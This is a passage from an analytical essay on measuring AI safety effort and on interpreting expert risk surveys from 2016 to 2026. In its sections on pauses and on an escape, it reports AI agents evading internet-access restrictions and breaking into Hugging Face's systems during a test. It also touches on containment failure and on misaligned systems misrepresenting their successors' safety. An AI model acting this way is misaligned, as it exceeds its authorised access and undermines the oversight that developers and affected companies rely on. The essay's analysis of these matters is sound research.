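The counts also leave out academics who do similar research without calling it AI safety, and company staff who work on safety some of the time. McAleese counts 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which one reader found surprisingly few. The non-technical total may instead be too high. It includes 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but someone who works there guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerns the governance of very advanced AI.

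FHI closed in 2024, and McAleese records that MIRI ended its technical research the same year, although he counts five FTEs there who now do advocacy. These two institutes did almost all AI safety work in 2014. A forecaster who wants a fixed-year estimate for 2014 therefore has to imagine today's field with most of its people removed and the two institutes' research programmes restored.

### Counting money

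Money has grown faster than staff. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, covers thirteen funders. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information.

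| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | The funder's own total for 2025 is $351m, for a narrower set of programmes |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | It had published no list of these grants by November |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | It has removed the page that stated this target |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | This is a maximum and includes its other causes |
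| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | This is a target for the end of the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Some recommendations may still change |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32m | about $138m | Some pass on money from larger funders |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice. If we include only Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which have the firmest figures, the total still rises from about $440 million to over $1 billion.

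Manifund's figure is not directly comparable with the $1.75 million that the whole field spent in 2014, so the two don't show that safety spending has grown a thousandfold. Manifund counts what philanthropists give away and leaves out what companies and governments spend on their own safety teams, while the 2014 figure is an estimate of what organisations spent on their work that year. A grant can also pay for several years of work. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Counting both in full in 2026 would overstate that year's effort and understate that of the next two years.

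A forecaster in 2026 has to decide whether "current effort" means the work people are doing now or the work that funders have already agreed to pay for. The gap between the two is unusually large because organisations can't hire as fast as money is arriving. Coefficient Giving says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff is the main limit on its grants. It is also deliberately giving money early, since new organisations need time to hire and make plans.

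Funding can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund began giving money to AI safety in 2022 and closed the same year, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund gave away $5–6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025. It closed in August 2026, and its organisers replaced it with a new fund that started with about $1 million. These sums are small beside Coefficient Giving's, but relying on one organisation for most of the money is also a risk. A forecaster's view of future effort then depends heavily on whether they expect that organisation's donors to change their minds.

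### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States both set up AI safety institutes in 2023 and dropped "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

They have since diverged. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the British government announced an additional £120 million for its institute, which tests new models and helps develop technical standards, and £165 million for protection against biological threats. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) adds that the same budget included £40 million for a new unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving "rogue" AI agents, which act on their own in ways their developers didn't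 authorise.

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. The centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute now also runs the centre. The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress began to ask why.

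McAleese's figures show a similar difference in size, with 75 FTEs at the British institute in 2025 and 10 at the American one. A forecaster who counted government institutes would have missed almost everything that changed between 2023 and 2026, because each country had one institute in both years.

In June, a House committee approved a bill to write the American centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). This is an early step, but if the bill becomes law, a later administration would find it harder to close the centre.

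The White House has taken more control of the centre. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, and that a White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by La Nación worry that politicians or the technology industry could influence the centre's findings. Others think closeness to the president might bring it more attention and money. If both groups are right, the move could weaken the centre's independence and increase its budget, and a forecaster would have to decide which effect matters more for preventing a catastrophe.

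Britain's new funding also followed bad news. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the announcement on 24 October to several incidents in which AI models got out of control during testing. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that much of the web uses. A forecaster who lowered her estimate because Britain added £120 million for safety would also need to consider why it did so.

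### Promises, laws and pauses

Companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023. These documents list dangerous capabilities a model might acquire, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and describe how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. The frameworks were voluntary at first, and each company can still rewrite its own.

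Binding rules came later. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer can weaken its framework but must publish the new version and explain the change.

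Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Carlsmith had described this kind of competitive pressure in 2021.

Whether this reduced safety effort depends on how likely Anthropic was to keep the pledge. Someone who had always expected the company to abandon it under pressure has little reason to change an all-things-considered estimate. The new policy also introduced regular reports on risk, which might help. But a forecaster who made a frozen-effort estimate in 2025 and took the company's policy at face value was assuming a promise that no longer exists. Repeating the estimate in March 2026 would have meant assuming weaker commitments, even though there were more safety staff and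 much more money.

Later that year, developers did pause some of their work. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run. The same month, Anthropic reported that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access.

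Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause in February and paused some training anyway a few months later. Counts of staff or money don't capture either event, although a pause can cost a company more than its whole safety team. The pauses partly support Garfinkel's view that people will respond when systems fail in alarming ways. But they were short or partial, the companies chose the terms themselves, and competitors that had no incident of their own had no obligation to stop.

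The White House took a similar approach in September. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) lists President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the signatories of a new accord. The companies agreed to monitor what their most advanced models can do, and whether the models behave as intended, during both training and use. They are also supposed to pay for independent outside assessments and set up independent board committees to receive the results and make sure the company fixes any problems.

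These practices are fairly demanding, but the accord is voluntary, and the strongest claim made for it is that it is "morally binding". A White House group followed, with 120 days to recommend what the government should do, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. A forecaster in late 2026 could reasonably count the accord as a present commitment and the group's recommendations as one possible path for future effort.

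The same month's executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. For now, both terms cover the same technologies. TechRadar points out that researchers already use "superintelligence" in a narrower sense, as McAleese did in 2022. So an American official who estimates the risk from "super intelligence" in 2027 might mean the risk from AI in general.

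Some funders are now paying for safety measures that no law requires. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered a prize of $5–20 million for getting AI companies to inspect one another's security, partly to prevent models from escaping the isolated environments where developers test them. Companies that don't take part lose the chance to win the prize but face no other penalty.

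### An escape with the institutions in place

One of these escapes happened in July 2026. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Coefficient Giving, the agents coordinated the hack over several days.

By then OpenAI had a safety team and a published framework, Britain and the United States had institutes for testing models, and laws in Europe and California required developers to report serious incidents. Judged by its institutions, the safety baseline looked much stronger than in 2014, but these measures did not keep the agents contained. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it took another four days to find that its own agents had probably carried it out.

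The safety field was more useful afterwards. Redwood Research's chief scientist and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, helped conduct an independent investigation. McAleese's count includes both organisations, with 41 FTEs between them in 2025. Investigators learned a good deal about what the agents had done, and OpenAI paused some of its work. In the terms of Carlsmith's report, containment failed but people could still correct the failure.

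That may be reassuring about an attack on one company's computers, but Carlsmith's worry about systems that hide their failures still applies to more capable AI.

The incident also doesn't mean that safety effort achieved nothing, because safeguards could have improved a great deal between 2022 and 2026 and still fallen further behind the systems they were meant to contain. A 2022 model could not have carried out such an attack, so even that year's weak containment would probably have held.

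### Four measures of the baseline

"Current effort" could mean how much money the world spends on safety, how much it spends on safety compared with AI development, what rules require developers to do, or how well safeguards work in practice. These measures give different results for 2022 to 2026.

| Measure | Change from 2022 to 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute spending and staff | Large rise | The growth of AI itself, and whether the work helps |
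| Spending or staff relative to AI development | Unclear; staff seem to have fallen behind | Safety work that doesn't need to grow with the industry |
| Binding obligations | Rise, from almost none | Voluntary pauses, broken promises and poor enforcement |
| Safeguards that work in practice | Unclear; better tools, but harder systems to contain | How much effort the result required |

Absolute and relative measures give different results for staff numbers. McAleese's fitted curve shows technical safety staff growing by 21% a year. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of people working on AI capabilities grows by 30–40% a year. At those rates, safety staff would grow by 77% over three years, but the number of safety staff per capabilities worker would fall by about a fifth to a third.

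Funding may show a different trend for 2026. Philanthropic funding for safety will roughly triple that year if Manifund's expected figures are right, while spending on AI development is growing more slowly. But safety spending starts from a tiny base. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, calls the current computing boom the largest infrastructure project in human history, according to Indian Defense News. Safety's share of the money could grow for years and still be negligible.

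The relative measure may not be the right one. Theoretical research may not need to grow with the industry, because if somebody found a reliable method for aligning advanced AI, every company could use it. Testing is different because each new model needs to be tested, so an institute with a constant budget will examine a shrinking share of models if developers release more every year. A sensible baseline might therefore hold theoretical work constant and let testing grow with the industry, though nobody seems to have asked forecasters to use one like this.

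The choice matters most for a frozen-effort estimate over a long period. The label "given current effort" could apply to any of four such estimates. Suppose the AI industry grows by 35% a year for ten years, to about 20 times its present size. If the forecaster freezes absolute safety spending at its 2026 level, safety's share falls to one-twentieth of what it is now by 2036. If she freezes the share, safety spending also grows twentyfold. If she freezes obligations, the laws of 2026 stay as they are and companies can spend whatever they like. If she assumes that safeguards stay as reliable as they are now, somebody has to keep improving them as models become more capable, which could take much more than a twentyfold increase in spending.

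Reliability of safeguards is the closest of these measures to what we care about, but the worst for separating a baseline shift from a belief change. Containment may fail because of too little effort, a problem that is harder than people thought, or both, so a baseline defined by results includes part of the problem's difficulty. A forecaster who says that such a baseline has got worse might mean that people are doing less safety work or that AI systems have become harder to control. The division in the first section therefore needs a measure of what people put in, such as staff, money or rules, even though none of these is a good measure of safety.

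### When AI systems do the safety work

Counting people is a less accurate way to measure safety effort once AI systems do some of the research. Two teams of ten are the same size in McAleese's spreadsheet, even if one has thousands of AI agents running experiments.

Some of the largest new resources for AI safety and security are computing power and credits for using AI models. HM Treasury announced that OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice what the government is spending on the lab. Manifund reports that Nvidia has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Coefficient Giving has been encouraging the organisations it supports to ask for larger computing budgets. A head count includes none of this, and a count of cash grants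 would leave out the model credits and Nvidia's computing power.

It would help to convert the AI systems' work into FTEs, but the exchange rate is unclear. The limit may be how quickly people can check the results. Suppose that a person needs a fraction *c* of a working day to check what an AI system produces in place of one human researcher's day of work. Somebody who does nothing but check can then approve at most 1/*c* researcher-days of work each day. With McAleese's 1,100 FTEs, that gives:

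| Checking time per researcher-day of AI work (invented) | Most work that 1,100 people could approve |
|---|---|
| A full day | 1,100 FTEs |
| A quarter of a day | 4,400 FTEs |
| One-fiftieth of a day | 55,000 FTEs |

The true value of *c* surely varies with the type of research. Checking is quick when an experiment has a clear score, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocks, but slow when the result is an argument about how a future system would behave, like the work MIRI and FHI did in 2014. Automated research could therefore multiply some parts of safety effort by fifty and leave others nearly unchanged. If the neglected parts turn out to be necessary, the problem will remain unsolved despite the enormous total effort.

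People could also stop checking, and then there would be no limit on the amount of apparent research. Not all of it should count as safety effort, because the results might be wrong in ways that look convincing, and misaligned AI systems might have reasons to make their successors look safer than they are. The value of automated safety work therefore depends partly on whether earlier safety work succeeded, a weakness that human work mostly lacks.

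A forecaster making a frozen-effort estimate can hold the number of safety researchers constant, but she also has to decide whether to freeze their tools. If there are as many researchers in 2030 as in 2026, but they use 2030's AI systems, they may get far more done than they do now. If she freezes the tools too, she has to imagine researchers who study the most advanced AI systems but don't use them. Letting the tools improve is more natural, but it allows effort to grow without limit in an estimate meant to hold it constant.

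AI systems help AI developers as well as safety researchers. If they made safety research and AI development ten times faster, researchers would do ten years' worth of safety work in a year, but they might also have only a tenth of the time before superintelligence arrives. On McAleese's 2022 model, the two effects would cancel out. In practice, work that depends on institutions, such as passing laws or persuading governments to cooperate, would not speed up and so would fall behind.

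### Safety work that speeds up AI

So far it has been fair to assume that more safety effort makes catastrophe less likely, or at least does no harm. Some people in the field doubt this, because they think safety researchers have made advanced AI arrive sooner.

The critics' best-known example is a method of training AI models on people's judgements of the models' answers. Christiano and others developed it partly as a step towards aligning much more capable systems. OpenAI then used it to make a language model follow instructions well enough for the public to enjoy talking to it. That model became ChatGPT, which drew heavy investment into AI. Critics also point to companies such as Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI because they wanted to develop AI more safely, and which now competes to build the most capable models in the world.

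Defenders of this work reply that companies already had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, so if safety researchers hadn't found this method, somebody else would probably have found it or something similar soon. Researchers also learned a lot from studying models that people use. And ChatGPT excited investors, but it also alarmed governments, so some of the safety institutes and laws that followed might have come later without it.

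McAleese's figure of one point of risk a year gives a rough way to compare the two sides. Suppose that a research programme removes *s* points of risk directly and brings superintelligence forward by *d* years. Then:

net reduction in risk = s − 1 point × d

A programme that removed three points of risk but shortened the time available by one year would be well worth having. If it shortened that time by four years, the world would have been safer without it. The disagreement is mostly about *d*, which nobody can measure because it depends on when other people would have made the same discovery. The defenders' point about commercial incentives seems strong to me only for methods that make a product better. It is a much weaker defence of founding another frontier company, because a new competitor can change how fast everyone else moves.

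Other safety work is meant to slow AI down. According to Manifund, Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wants to pay for efforts to establish speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. A million dollars for a campaign to limit the speed of AI development adds as much to total safety spending as a million dollars for better training methods, but the campaign could delay superintelligence while the training methods could bring it sooner.

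## Surveys and forecasting panels, 2016 to 2026

Between 2016 and 2024 the safety field gained a great deal of money and staff. Over the same years AI Impacts ran four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, using nearly the same questions each time, so the results might show whether the growth made researchers less worried. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% in each of the first three surveys. Respondents may think the extra safety work achieved nothing, but other explanations fit equally well.

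### The AI Impacts surveys

The latest results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, but respondents answered in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

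| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of HLMI by | Median catastrophe estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% (extremely bad outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% (extremely bad outcome) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% (extremely bad outcome, and extinction or disempowerment) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 10% (extinction or disempowerment) |

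High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) here means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Müller and Bostrom used the same term with a less demanding definition.

The table covers two questions. For the older one, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Müller and Bostrom's question had the same form. For the newer one, respondents give the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. They aren't told to assume that anyone builds HLMI, and the question has no deadline, although some respondents get a version limited to the next 100 years.

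Neither question mentions safety effort. As with the surveys before 2015, the wording suggests all-things-considered estimates, but under Rowe and Beard's convention they would be frozen-effort estimates. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* makes clear that the assumption that science will continue "without major negative disruption" again applies only to the forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. McAleese put the 5% from 2016 in the same table as Ord's 10%, although only Ord had explained whether his figure assumed future safety effort.

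The survey questions have changed less than the sample. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of that year's questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022. The first two surveys covered authors at two conferences, while the 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), covered authors at six venues. Frontier companies have been publishing less at these venues, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve.

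On the newer question, the median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3% in 2024 (Portfolio). People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% for years and then jump to 10% when a few respondents change their minds. In 2023, AI Impacts found that between a third and a half of participants gave 10% or more, depending on the question. In 2024, the share was 51% across three versions of the newer question. If it had been 49%, the median for those versions together would have been below 10%, quite possibly still 5%.

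Differences in wording can produce a gap just as large within one year. In 2023, some respondents estimated only the risk of extinction or disempowerment caused by humans failing to control AI. Their median was 10%, against 5% for the question that covered every cause. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the gap must come from the phrasing or from which respondents got each version. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that all the versions put the median at 5% or more, and concludes that this finding is robust. That seems right, but knowing that the median is at least 5% doesn't show whether it has risen from 5% to 10%.

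Readers could also misdate the latest figure, 10%, as they could Müller and Bostrom's. It was published two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but respondents answered before that attack, before California's SB 53 took effect, and before any of the 2026 training pauses. If they were assuming the current amount of safety work, they meant the amount in December 2024.

### Whether society should do more

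In each survey, AI Impacts has also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research relative to how much it currently does. This question refers to present effort, but the level of effort used for comparison changes every year.

| Survey | Share answering "more" or "much more" | What "currently" included |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 49% | A field spending about $6.6 million a year |
| 2022 | 69% | About 400 FTEs |
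| 2023 | 70% | Company frameworks and plans for government institutes |
| December 2024 | 72% | $168 million committed that year by one funder |

The first two shares come from AI Impacts, the third from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and the last from Portfolio.

A respondent should answer "more" when she wants more safety research than she thinks there is. Suppose that in 2016 she wanted about $20 million a year spent on it. The field was spending a third of that, so she answered "more". By 2024 a single funder was committing over eight times her preferred amount. If she knew this and gave the same answer, the amount she wanted must have grown more than eightfold.

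The field's growth makes the rise from 49% to 69% in the share of researchers who wanted more safety work more striking. If researchers had known about that growth and kept the same idea of how much safety work was enough, the share should have fallen or stayed level. Either many of them came to want much more, the 2022 survey reached a different mix of people, or respondents hadn't noticed the growth. The nearly constant share since then suggests that the amount of safety work researchers want has kept pace with the amount they think exists.

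The share of respondents answering "more" could also have stayed constant because they took "prioritise" to mean the proportion of attention or money that goes to safety. The number of safety staff seems to have grown more slowly than the number of staff who make AI more capable, so a respondent who wanted 5% of AI research to be about safety in both 2016 and 2024 could have answered "more" both times.

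The question can't show how much more safety research respondents want, because someone who would add 10% to the budget and someone who would multiply it by ten can give the same answer. It also doesn't show what they expect to happen. Someone can want much more safety research while being sure that nobody will fund it, or that governments are about to. The answers may also reflect worries other than extinction. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that AI's potential to make false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main worry.

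If the share fell to 50% in a later survey, it would be hard to know whether that was good news. Researchers might be satisfied with a much larger safety field, or they might have stopped worrying.

The same difficulty affects a question about the speed of AI progress. In 2024, 34% of respondents said faster progress than at present would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 29% chose the current pace and 34% chose slower progress. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. These respondents may have become more cautious, or AI progress may have sped up to a pace they had always disliked.

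### The tournament and the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies ways to improve forecasts, ran a four-month tournament on existential risks in 2022. The participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. According to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, they estimated both the chance of extinction and the chance of a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period.

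The tournament's median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the result as near 3% and leaves out the superforecasters' much lower estimate.

The institute asked a similar question about catastrophe in spring 2026, in the ninth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports the medians.

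| Chance that AI causes the death of about 10% of humanity or more | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts on the 2026 panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters on the 2026 panel | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The tournament took place before ChatGPT, the government institutes and the first company frameworks, so the state of safety work was very different when the two sets of estimates were made. In the first pair of rows, the experts' estimate for this century falls from 12% to 5%, probably more because the institute recruited the two groups of experts separately than because of anything that happened in safety. A journalist could still report that fall as experts becoming less than half as worried, and use the second pair of rows to report that superforecasters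 had become slightly more worried.

The superforecasters' estimate of the risk by 2100 hardly changed in four years, but their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold while the time remaining fell from eight years to four. The implied risk per year is therefore about twenty times as high. This ratio is weak evidence, because the absolute numbers are tiny and people are bad at telling 0.01% from 0.1%. Still, forecasters can keep the same estimate for the century while substantially changing when they expect the danger.

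Both projects seem to ask for all-things-considered estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel judges how likely a catastrophe on this scale is, with no condition about policy or safety work. Superforecasters in particular have built their records on questions that were later checked against what happened, so one who expected governments to ban dangerous systems would be making a mistake if she left this out of her estimate.

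Some forecasters say they count on society to respond. According to Insider.gr, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that the risk would be considerably lower if AI advanced more slowly and society had a chance to adapt. A reader commenting on Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, argued that some low forecasts must already allow for governments banning or restricting the technology, so citing them as a reason for governments to do nothing would be a mistake.

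### Questions that vary the conditions

The panel also gave estimates on the assumption that AI progress would be "rapid", and both groups' figures roughly doubled. The assumption specifies how fast AI advances but leaves each forecaster to guess how much safety work gets done. Rapid progress leaves fewer years for safety work, as in McAleese's model, but it might also frighten governments into doing more each year. The doubling combines every effect the forecasters associated with rapid progress, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of safety work alone.

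The same is true of the Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which AI models produce weekly forecasts of catastrophe. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. It would be easy to have them estimate the risk at a fixed level of safety effort too, since they can answer extra questions without fatigue, but these would be the models' estimates and not the experts'.

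An audience survey at Harvard came closer to changing the assumed response. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers adapted the AI Impacts question by adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the 16.2% from AI researchers in 2023. The word presumably meant that nobody would hold AI back. That is a condition about effort, although alignment research could continue without restrictions on AI. The audience had also chosen to attend an event about the danger, answered more than two years after the researchers, and picked from ranges instead of writing a number, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the added word.

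*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the clearest attempt to compare estimates under different levels of safety effort. In late 2025, an MIT-led group had 272 experts rate 24 risks over three rounds. Following the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, saw one another's reasoning and could revise their ratings. For each risk, they estimated the probability of catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual and with pragmatic mitigations. The estimate was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual, and for five with the mitigations.

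Qazinform's news report *What catastrophes could AI cause by 2030?* gives some of the individual figures. It lists a 21.5% chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities and 16.6% from competition between developers, both under business as usual. Its figures for environmental damage (12%) and for inequality and unemployment (11%) assume the mitigations. Ranking the four risks from these figures would mean comparing estimates with different safety baselines.

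The figures for competition show roughly how much the experts thought mitigation would reduce a risk. Competition isn't among the five risks that stayed above 10% with mitigation, but IDM reports that all 24 stayed above 5%. So the experts' estimate for competition fell from 16.6% to between 5% and 10%, a reduction of 40% to 70%.

These results can't be applied to extinction. The study counts a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which is a tenth of the damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise and far short of extinction. Experts who give both figures in one sitting may also feel obliged to make the second one lower. But the design is good because the same people judged the same risk in the same year at two levels of effort, so differences between respondents or years can't explain the gap. If the organisers repeated the study with the same list of mitigations, part of the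 safety baseline would stay constant in the second scenario, but "business as usual" would keep changing.

### What a flat median fits

The AI Impacts surveys include nothing like this second scenario, so the 5% that appeared in 2016, 2022 and 2023 is very hard to interpret. As an illustration, four hypothetical researchers each answer 5% in both 2016 and 2023. The figures in the last column are also invented.

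| What the researcher thinks in 2023 | 2016 answer | 2023 answer | 2023 answer at 2016 effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety effort makes no difference | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Effort helps, and it grew exactly as she expected | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| Effort helps and grew more than she expected, but AI looks more dangerous | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Effort helps, but she hasn't noticed that it grew | 5% | 5% | 5% |

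In 2016, the third researcher thought there was a 50% chance that safety work would grow. She put the risk of catastrophe at 8% if it didn't and 2% if it did, for an overall estimate of 5%. Safety work did grow, which alone would have lowered her overall estimate to 2%. But bad news about AI raised her estimate of the risk with the additional safety work from 2% to 5%, so her overall estimate was again 5%.

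The published medians can't distinguish between these four researchers. A question about a fixed year, which would get the answers in the last column, would distinguish the second and third researchers from each other and from the other two. Distinguishing the first from the fourth would also require asking how much safety effort they think there is.

Other answers in the surveys are some evidence against the first explanation, though not decisive. About 70% of respondents wanted more safety research, which would be odd if most of them thought it made no difference. But they may want it for the sake of privacy or reliable software and think it useless against extinction. The answers are also evidence only of what researchers believe, and researchers could be overestimating or underestimating what safety work has achieved.

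The forecasts of HLMI offer some support for the third explanation. Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2059 to 2047. If a year of alignment work removes one percentage point of risk, as McAleese guesses, losing twelve years would add twelve points, more than tripling an estimate of 5%. Yet the median risk estimate did not change. Perhaps good news about safety offset the bad news about timing, but the surveys don't establish this. The wider sample in 2023 could also have brought in less worried people, and many respondents may not think that the risk depends on the date at all.

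Testing the second explanation requires knowing how much growth in safety effort respondents expected in 2016, and AI Impacts didn't ask. The Forecasting Research Institute has started to collect forecasts of this kind. In the same wave as its question about catastrophe, it asked when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. If a major government does so much earlier than the panel expected, and the panel's catastrophe estimate stays at 5%, expected growth will be a poor explanation.

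The discussion so far treats the answers as all-things-considered estimates. If they were frozen-effort estimates, which assume that safety work stays at its current level, the second researcher would have said 8% in 2016 and 5% in 2023, rather than 5% both times, because her first answer would have left out the growth she expected. A flat series would then mean that effort makes no difference, that worse news cancelled its effect, or that respondents missed the change. The possible explanations for a flat series therefore depend on how a reader interprets the question, and the question itself only weakly favours one interpretation.

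The median could also hide a great deal of movement. AI Impacts surveyed a new sample each time, so nobody knows whether individual researchers changed their minds. Half of them could have become more worried and half less without changing the median. Answers varied widely enough to allow this. Hanania reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more.

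A more sceptical view is that these answers barely reflect changes in the danger or in safety work. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such figures don't come from any validated model, and that today's are no more rigorous than those of 2024. One of the essay's two writers advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so this isn't an objection to forecasting in general. If "5%" is mostly a way of saying "unlikely, but worth worrying about", people could keep giving that figure after both a tenfold increase in safety spending and a large increase in the danger. The same criticism applies equally to the rise in 2024, which people who worry about AI may be more inclined to take at face value.

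### Whether researchers know the baseline

Researchers who know little about AI safety could plausibly have missed the growth in safety work. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how familiar researchers were with some AI safety ideas. He emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience, most of whom had published at a conference that AI Impacts also draws on for its surveys, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and 9% worked on AI safety.

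| Concept | Never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than people) | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence (the tendency of very different goals to give an AI the same subgoals, such as staying switched on) | 63% | 21% |

The paper's abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little about it. The sample probably overstates familiarity in the wider profession, because Field included safety researchers from his own fellowship programme and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. Among academics, 70% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

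Field asked about concepts, not about how many people work on AI safety, what they spend, or whether any government tests models. A researcher could follow the news about safety institutes without meeting the phrase "scalable oversight". But scalable oversight is one of the field's main research programmes, and somebody who has barely heard of it can hardly know how many people work on it or whether they are making progress. Many respondents to the AI Impacts question therefore probably relied on a general impression of the field to judge what "currently" meant, and that impression may have been several years old.

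Safety work can lower someone's stated risk only if they know about it or expected it. Suppose 60% of a sample don't know that the field has grown, and the other 40% reduce their estimates by a fifth because of it. A median of 5% could easily stay the same, especially if people round their answers.

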